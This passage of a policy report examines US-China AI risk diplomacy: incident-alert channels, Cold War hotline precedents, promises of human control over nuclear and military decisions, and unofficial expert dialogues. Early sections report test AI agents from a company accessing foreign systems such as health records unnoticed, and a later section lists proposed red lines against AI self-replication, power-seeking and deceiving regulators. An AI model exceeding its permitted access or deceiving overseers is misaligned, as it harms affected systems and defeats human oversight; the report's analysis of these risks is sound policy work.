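OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Canberra. In the Chinese case, federal rules would mostly leave an American company to decide whether to tell Washington. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies involved reported them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But the law's definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so quiet access to health statistics would probably not meet it.

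The federal government is working on this step. *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks* (UA.News) reports that on 12 November Trump's AI advisers heard about progress on national standards under which developers would report security incidents. Congress might go further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a supermajority could support mandatory reporting to Congress. The officials running the channel would need those reports too.

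American officials must then establish what happened and decide whether to tell Beijing. They would have reasons to keep quiet. Alerting Beijing would mean admitting fault, and it may reveal a security weakness that the agent exploited. It would also prompt Chinese investigators to search the system thoroughly, and they might find any access that American intelligence had to it. Someone needs the authority to overrule these objections quickly, and neither government has said who that would be.

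A useful alert would state which Chinese system the agent accessed and when, which internet addresses it used, and whether the agent was still running. A standard form agreed in advance would let officials send what they know first and the rest later.

The Chinese side would reply to confirm receipt, ask the operator of the health system to check its logs, and send back questions. It might already know about the intrusion, because China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report a sizeable incident to the authorities within one hour, and most other operators within four.

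**Reassurance.** Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the explanation, which a real attacker would also offer. The details in the alert help only if Chinese investigators can check them against their own logs. An alert that arrives before the victim notices the intrusion is good evidence of an accident, because a spy would have no reason to reveal it and lose access. The same alert is very weak evidence once China has protested, so the longer the company takes to find and report the problem, the more likely the alert is to come too late to be convincing.

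A line between governments cannot carry a warning until a company has detected and reported the incident. If the two governments completed their part in an hour, Beijing would hear of the incident 84 days and one hour after it happened, and if they took a week, it would hear after 91 days. In the Australian case, requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have saved between 7 and 37 days. Closer monitoring of the test could have saved 44 days or more, far more than any improvement to the line itself.

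Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that a state-to-state line for AI is pointless without regulation of the companies. The step-by-step case mostly supports her, but "pointless" is too strong because governments can also use the line to ask questions. If the Chinese operator noticed the intrusion first, Beijing could send the internet addresses to Washington and ask whose agent was responsible. American companies would then know what to look for. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, whereas the Medicare access, which nobody had complained about, went unnoticed for more than six weeks. A complaint from the victim probably speeds up the search, although the comparison is rough because the Hugging Face attack was much larger and easier to spot.

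Even four days would be no use in a crisis that unfolds within minutes. To respond in time, the people staffing the American end of the line would need to be able to reach, at any hour, an engineer at each frontier company who has the authority to shut an agent down. Beijing would need the same arrangement with Chinese companies.

### Earlier lines between rival powers

News reports have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on that line in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow diplomatic messages were. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its messages by telegraph runner. Steven Miller writes in a 2020 essay for the Stanley Center that the idea of a direct link failed to win support in 1958, and that the Americans revived it in a paper of 12 December 1962, two months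 after the crisis.

The link was a teleprinter, which sent written text. It was working by the end of August 1963, about ten weeks after the signing. The AI channel had had roughly as long by early December 2026, but the 1963 agreement included an annex specifying the circuits and equipment, so the technicians could start at once.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. An AI alert would have a similar purpose, but an American president would depend on a private company for the facts, whereas Johnson commanded the aircraft and knew their orders.

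The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 took a different approach by setting rules of behaviour for American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other and had collided several times. The ships would keep clear of each other's formations, would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons, and would use agreed signals to show what they were doing. The two navies also exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

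Much of this agreement's value came from what it settled in advance. Captains knew which manoeuvres were prohibited and what each signal meant, and sailors reviewed incidents. The AI channel has nothing comparable yet. LaRoche makes a related criticism, summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. They could start with simple rules, such as requiring companies to keep test agents off the open internet unless a person is watching, and requiring every agent to carry a mark that identifies its developer.

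A third precedent, the closest to what Bessent has described, is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centres exchange standard notifications under arms control treaties around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks filling in such forms would make governments think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise avoid. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, so the model can cover more than missiles. But unlike arms control notifications, in which governments report on their own weapons, AI notifications would rely on what companies had told them.

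### A line that nobody answers

The United States and China agreed on a link between their leaders in 1998, opened a defence telephone link in 2008 and provided for a hotline in their 2015 cyber agreement. Lawfare suggests that they could agree to discuss AI incidents on these existing lines. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for a separate line, saying the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A general answering the defence link may not have the expertise to discuss an AI agent's logs, so the case for a separate line, or at least separate staff, is fairly strong.

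New equipment will not help, though, if one side refuses to talk. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Beijing had also left American calls unanswered in earlier crises. Some Chinese strategists think a dependable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger.

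Advocates of hotlines concede much of this. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and catastrophic risk, acknowledges that their effect in crises is highly uncertain and that nobody has tested them in a nuclear war. It argues that a line with even a very small chance of limiting such a war is worth having, because the war could kill so many people. Since a line costs little, this is persuasive for one meant to stop a nuclear war. The argument gives less reason to think an AI channel would work in the more ordinary cases for which Bessent seems to want it.

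A better reply for those cases is that an alert differs from a request to talk. Austin needed Wei to pick up the phone, but a written notification reaches its recipient even when relations are tense. The recipient has good reason to read it, since it contains facts about an intrusion into its own systems, and Beijing could use that information even if it refused to answer.

This reply does not remove another weakness, which is that a government may receive an explanation but be unable to check it. The day before the balloon was shot down, China said publicly that it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, but offered little that the Americans could check. Washington did not accept the explanation and called it a spy balloon.

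## Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

In November 2024, the United States and China promised in writing that humans, not AI systems, would make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Bessent says that at a meeting in November 2026 they promised the same for military decisions in general. No text contains the second promise, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the military.

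### The Lima statement

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Both sentences appear in passages about AI but don't mention it themselves. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) adds the words "instead of AI".

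According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout leaves this out, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the next day by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes it in similar words. The Lima meeting therefore produced an agreed text, the second grade of result, on both points. The sentence about prudence is a very weak commitment, since no government would admit to developing weapons imprudently. The nuclear sentence is more specific because it identifies a decision and who must make it.

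The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, a Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China had pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and its 2021 position paper on military AI called for weapon systems to stay under human control. But it did not publicly rule out a role for AI in a nuclear launch until Lima, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

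The agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), although experts from both countries had discussed the idea for years in unofficial talks. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside but now did. He also told reporters that he had no assurance Trump would carry it out, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

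### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the second promise in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

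Bessent treated these as one agreement, but the first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would cover only the order that starts a campaign. Negotiators drafting a joint text would have had to choose between them, but VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

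The Chinese readout in Global Times does not confirm Bessent's account, because Xi's remark that AI should stay under human control does not show that Trump agreed. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, and Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent. But this evidence establishes only that a meeting took place in Shenzhen, not that it produced an agreement.

Trump and Xi could have included the promise in a joint declaration they issued the same day with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, at the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must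 never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments' texts differ mainly in the order in which they name the countries, so the omission is not unique to the Chinese version. The sentence from Lima would have fitted easily into the fourth point. Perhaps Russia objected, or nobody proposed it.

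Still, launching a nuclear weapon is clearly a major military action, so if Bessent described the agreement correctly, the Trump administration has accepted, at least orally, the principle Biden agreed to in Lima.

### What counts as human control

Everyone can agree that a computer should not start a nuclear war by itself. Wording a promise is harder, because people and software can share a decision in many ways and the wording determines which of them the promise rules out.

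Suppose first that an AI system only advises. It recommends that the president retaliate against an attack, and he approves. This satisfies the Lima statement and every version of Bessent's, because a person made the decision. But the president controlled the decision only if he had some way to tell whether the advice was wrong. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says operators under pressure may rely too heavily on AI because its recommendations look more objective than human judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the same could happen to commanders in wartime unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people.

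In September 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a mistaken intelligence report written with AI. Senior officials found the mistake in time, but people had made every decision, so a rule that merely required human involvement would have allowed the interception.

A second hard case is AI that filters warning data. RSIS describes nuclear command as a set of connected systems that detect threats, plan, support decisions, manage forces and carry out orders. The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow software that chooses which alarms an officer sees, even though that software could determine the outcome before any person was involved.

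If a nuclear warning system checked its sensors once a second and wrongly reported an attack once in a million checks, it would raise a false alarm about every twelve days. Good software could filter out most of these. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to rely on simulations, and nobody could be sure how the software would perform in a real crisis.

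On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A modern automated filter might have discarded the alarm before he saw it, or passed it on with a high confidence score, which would have made it much harder for him to dismiss.

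A declaration that 61 states supported in Seoul in September 2024 deals with this problem better than the Lima statement does. It calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", according to the text in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. Filtering alarms informs that decision, so a person would have to control the filtering too.

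Outside nuclear weapons, the effect of a promise of human control depends largely on whether a person must approve each strike or only the whole operation. If a commander orders 500 drones to destroy the air defences around a city and the drones' software picks the targets, the operation meets Bessent's last version because a human launched it. It breaks his first version each time a drone selects a target without a person.

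The published policies of both countries seem to allow such an operation. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. China told other governments in 2022 that it considers autonomous weapons unacceptable if they combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Drones with a working recall signal would not fit that description. If Trump and Xi really agreed that humans must take part in every military decision, both countries would have to rewrite their rules.

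The other difficulty is time, because a person with the authority to refuse may have only seconds to use it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide before they fired, killing both airmen. Humans were involved in that decision by any definition, but they had little chance to correct the machine. Nuclear decisions allow somewhat longer, but a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and officers would spend part of that time confirming the attack.

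Under human control, the person approving a decision should have enough time to think, some information that does not come from the same AI system, and the authority to refuse. Armed forces could test for this in exercises by having the software give wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. If officers approved 95 out of 100 wrong recommendations, requiring their approval would provide little protection.

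### How the two countries have voted

The United States and China have taken positions on several non-binding international texts about military AI. These include texts from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, and texts that the UN General Assembly has voted on.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
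| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain | December 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
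| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the Blueprint. Two months later, China accepted the Lima sentence. Its position may have changed less than this suggests, because the Blueprint covers everything that informs a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, from which it could expect one in return.

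Support for REAIM had weakened by the time of the A Coruña summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still without the United States or China. Their absence is weak evidence about their nuclear policies, because the declaration doesn't cover human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that an expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on such control, but the final text left it out.

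On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), cites the Lima statement and urges other countries to make similar ones. It goes well beyond Lima by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system and urging nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice.

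No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining, according to RSIS. These votes don't show that any of them plans to automate its launch decisions. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though they have a declared policy of human control, which the text mentions. The nuclear states all seem to want to keep AI in their warning and planning systems without letting other countries set the terms.

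The United States voted against the broader resolution on military AI in 2025, after voting for a similar text in 2024, saying that it could lead to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The change of president explains this better than any change in the resolution. The Trump administration objects to international rules on AI in general, so bilateral understandings like the one in Shenzhen are the most likely route to a promise of human control.

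### Do these promises matter?

The argument that these promises matter has four premises. The first is that an AI system with control over weapons could start or escalate a war by mistake if it malfunctions, an intruder tampers with it or it produces false information. The General Assembly's resolution lists all these dangers, and few people dispute them.

The second premise is that a person would catch some of these mistakes. Petrov caught one, and so did the officials who stopped the interception of the Chinese ship, but the Patriot crew did not. The premise is therefore true only when the person has the time and information to judge.

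The third is that governments may hand decisions to AI anyway, because each fears that the other will act faster. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at A Coruña, Dawn reports. All countries would be safer if they all held back, but none wants to do so alone. Liao told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. The pressure is strong in air defence and drone warfare, where the slower side can lose within minutes. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because both countries have missiles that could survive a first strike. The United States has them on submarines, and China has them on submarines and mobile launchers. Their leaders therefore don't have to fire before they understand what has happened.

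The last premise is that a mutual promise reduces this pressure. It might reassure each government about the other, or help officials at home who want to resist automation. This premise is the weakest, and it faces three objections.

Both countries would probably keep humans in control of nuclear launches without any promise. The American policy predated the Lima statement, and Xi, who has spent years tightening his personal control over the armed forces, has no obvious reason to give any of that control to AI. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He defended the statement as a place to start, and said the longer-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on basically anything in this area.

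That is a reasonable defence of the Lima promise as diplomacy. A promise that requires no sacrifice today may also matter later, if better AI makes automation more tempting or a less cautious leader takes office. But there is no public evidence that Lima has changed anyone's conduct.

The objection does not hold for Shenzhen, because a promise to involve humans in all military decisions would be hard to keep. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Chinese forces are also developing drone swarms. Neither government has announced any change to these plans. That makes it more likely that Trump and Xi agreed only to the weakest of Bessent's three versions, which both armed forces could satisfy without changing anything.

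A second objection is that nobody can check whether either country is keeping its promise. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see what the software inside a command centre does. Neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, because an inspector could learn how to disable it. Even if inspections were allowed, engineers could change the software the next day.

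The two countries have made an unverifiable nuclear promise before. In 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, though crews could probably have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement was a friendly gesture, but it gave neither country a reason to plan differently.

Rivals can more safely trust a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches than that agreement, because breaking the promise would bring little benefit. A country whose missiles can survive an attack gains almost nothing by letting software fire them a few minutes sooner, and it risks a war that nobody wanted. The broad version of the Shenzhen understanding is harder to trust, because a side that let its drones choose their own targets could gain a real advantage in battle, and the other side might not find out until the fighting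 started.

Governments can also give partial evidence by publishing their rules, as the General Assembly asked, or by describing to each other how they train officers to question a computer's recommendation. These steps would not expose a government determined to cheat, but they would help against the more likely danger that armed forces adopt one useful piece of software after another until the final human approval is a formality.

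The remaining objection is that the terms are undefined. In the two years after Lima, the governments published no joint explanation of what "control" means. Supporters can reply that vague wording makes a first agreement possible and that details can follow. Sullivan meant roughly this when he spoke of needing to "start somewhere". Liao points out that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could cause a war or make one worse, so detailed rules written in 2024 might have covered the wrong things.

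But if the two sides read a vague promise differently, it could add an accusation of bad faith to a crisis. If the American forces had stopped the Chinese ship, Washington could have said that humans made every decision. Beijing could have replied that software had caused the interception and that the Americans had broken their word.

The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised would be a good place to narrow the terms. Officials could first ask whether each country allows software to discard a missile warning before anyone sees it. A yes or no answer would reveal very little about how the systems work, and it would extend the Lima promise to the stage where a false alarm begins.

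## Unofficial talks among researchers and former officials

American and Chinese researchers and former officials have held several private talks on AI, including those that preceded the Lima statement. These talks have continued under both Trump administrations and the Biden administration, and have been far more frequent than the two governments' own meetings on AI. Their influence on either government is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from participants.

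### How unofficial talks work

Professors and retired generals can suggest an idea without committing their government even to discussing it, which a diplomat cannot do. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the best-documented series of these talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this gives governments "total deniability". They can adopt an idea or ignore it. He adds that serving officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every issue, so they depend on outsiders to explore the options.

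Ideas from these talks are useful only if they reach serving officials. One group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Its American members discussed their plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and were due to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One member, a former official who spoke anonymously, said that passing on the results often means talking to old colleagues over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese members did something similar.

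This group had earlier role-played a scenario in which one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of a software error. The members soon recognised that neither government would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show it had tested the weapon thoroughly for safety, and that neither would let in the other's investigators. The group therefore began drafting standards for how each country should investigate its own accidents and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault.

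In one session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the toll was "one dead American". The former official who told DefenseScoop this story was not sure whether the Chinese official had been joking.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings proposed it to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who led the Tsinghua centre, at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have funded it.

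The teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). By June 2026 they had held 14, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, was leading the American team by early 2025.

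The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said at a public event that before the early rounds each team sent the other memos on how AI systems fail (transcript in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025)). If each country thinks the other doesn't understand what can go wrong with military AI, it will expect the other to rush and will be tempted to cut corners itself. Memos that show a good grasp of the dangers give each side less reason to do so.

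The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. She learned just as much from which scenarios each team chose to write as from the games themselves, because the choice showed what that team feared most.

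The main published product is a glossary, written after the teams found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. The first six terms they discussed, at a round in Munich in February 2024, included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions that agencies of the two governments had published, rather than trying to write a common definition of each term. Negotiators can therefore use the glossary to see where the other side means something different by a word, but it doesn't supply wording that both sides could sign.

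Some disagreements are about the technology itself. At the Brookings event, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more, because a leader who thinks a system has reached that level may be willing to let it make strategic decisions.

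Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, acknowledged that political tension had limited the dialogue's progress and that new sanctions made it harder to meet. Ryan Hass of Brookings describes the progress as "jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance.

### Scientists and companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus more on frontier models than on weapons. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Canadian pioneers of deep learning, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Each meeting has ended with a public statement.

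| Meeting | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five "red lines" for AI systems |
| Venice | September 2024 | Developers show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines, and an international body coordinates the rules |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Developers give safety assurances before release, and countries agree on red lines that others can verify |

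It is unclear whether the group met in 2026.

American AI companies have also taken part in private talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that usually mediates in Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation on safety and planned further talks on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values.

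The Chinese participants in the Geneva meetings came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, so American developers met Chinese academics who could explain Chinese thinking about risk but could not say what a Chinese company would do with its next model. The National Committee on US-China Relations says the digital economy dialogue it has run since 2019 includes corporate representatives, with an American team led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence.

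### What became of the Beijing red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

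About ten weeks later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement at the AI summit in Seoul. They listed severe risks of frontier models, including help with chemical and biological weapons, deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The last few words are very close to the Beijing text. The United States signed the statement. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

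The drafters had other sources for these ideas, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence. Researchers at METR had been testing models for what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and the governments had discussed deception and biological weapons at Bletchley four months before the Beijing meeting. The ministers also weakened the idea by treating these abilities as risks for which countries should work out thresholds, whereas the scientists wanted to prohibit them.

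Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and in May Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of safety commitments in Seoul. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company would choose its own level, so Zhipu did not have to adopt the lines set out in the Beijing statement.

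A standards committee under China's internet regulator published a safety framework in September 2024 that warns of AI systems replicating themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The framework overlaps with much of the first two red lines, but it again presents a list of risks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "red lines" among four priorities for AI in July 2026, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The term is too common to trace to one meeting.

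Each government has therefore endorsed or published some of the substance on its own, but the two have not adopted any of it together. In their September 2026 text, they promise only to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the Lima statement?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* states that five years of discussions in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue laid the groundwork for Biden and Xi's decision in Lima to endorse human control of nuclear launches, but offers no evidence for this. Kahl was more careful in January 2025, saying that the teams had agreed on the principle and that he was proud Biden and Xi had then endorsed it.

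The best supporting document is the article in which Brookings described its glossary. It dates from spring 2024, before the official talks in Geneva, and records a common understanding that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Well-connected Chinese experts had accepted the principle, in words close to those of the Lima statement, at least six months before Xi did. Brookings had also claimed the idea before the presidents made it famous.

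This doesn't show that the presidents' negotiators got the idea from the dialogue. The American negotiators had no need to, because human control was already US policy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to "maintain human control" over nuclear decisions, and the Lima statement uses the same phrase. If the dialogue had any influence, it must have been on the Chinese side.

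Official negotiation could also explain why Beijing agreed. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. He calls unofficial talks valuable but says there is "no substitute" for talks between governments, and he doesn't credit the unofficial talks with any part of the Lima result. Like Kahl, he has an interest in the account he gives, since he was responsible for the official negotiations.

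China may instead have needed little persuading. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are very unlikely to give a computer control over their most important decision. Sullivan replies that there is no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. Both may be right, since a promise that is easy to keep can still be awkward to make in front of an ally. China already showed signs in November 2023 that it might renounce AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). By then the experts had been meeting for four years and the official negotiations had probably begun, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

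Participants have made similar claims about earlier steps. The anonymous former official told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from Woodside without unofficial talks, because officials first had to feel comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, by an outside commentator, credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva. Hass, one of the dialogue's organisers, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic", which suggests that any such preparation was limited.

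The dialogue probably did make a modest difference to the outcome in Lima. Experts whom Chinese officials knew could explain to them what the Americans meant by human control, and say that they saw no trap in it. This is a guess, though, about how the Chinese government works. Testimony from a Chinese negotiator, or from any official on either side with no stake in the dialogue, would settle the question, but none seems to be public.

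### Who the participants speak for

An incident in April 2026 raised doubts about the independence of Chinese participants. At a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic staff to give Beijing access to Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the unofficial request alarmed the White House's National Security Council. Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that American officials thought it probably had Beijing's approval.

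If they were right, Beijing was using the meeting for the usual purpose of such talks, which is to try out a request it could disown, and it quickly got an answer. A Chinese expert with no connection to the state would be more independent but less useful, because nothing said to that person would reach a decision-maker. The American in the Thailand group took this view. He assumed someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and he didn't mind, because an intelligence report would deliver their message faster.

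American participants in these talks may accidentally reveal more than they want Beijing to hear. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide to choosing subjects for such talks, warns that participants could disclose AI capabilities that their government wants to keep secret. The danger is greatest when company staff attend, since they know the most about unreleased models.

Another worry is that the same people keep meeting. Xiao Qian, Lu Chuanying and Dong Ting spoke for the Chinese team at the Brookings event in January 2025 and wrote three of the five essays in the Tsinghua report of June 2026. Experts who have known each other for years may come to agree with one another more than with their own officials. Meserole sees this familiarity as an advantage, because personal relationships formed before the pandemic kept the dialogue going online. Xiao says that more than 20 other Chinese experts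 contribute between rounds.

The more serious problem now may be access in Washington. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman under Barack Obama. Their contacts are mostly in defence and foreign policy, whereas Bessent's Treasury now runs the official AI dialogue. There seems to be no public account of the Trump administration consulting any of these groups as the Pentagon consulted the Thailand group in 2024. Edelman responds that unofficial talks cannot claim better access than official ones and should offer better ideas, but someone in government still has to take up those ideas.

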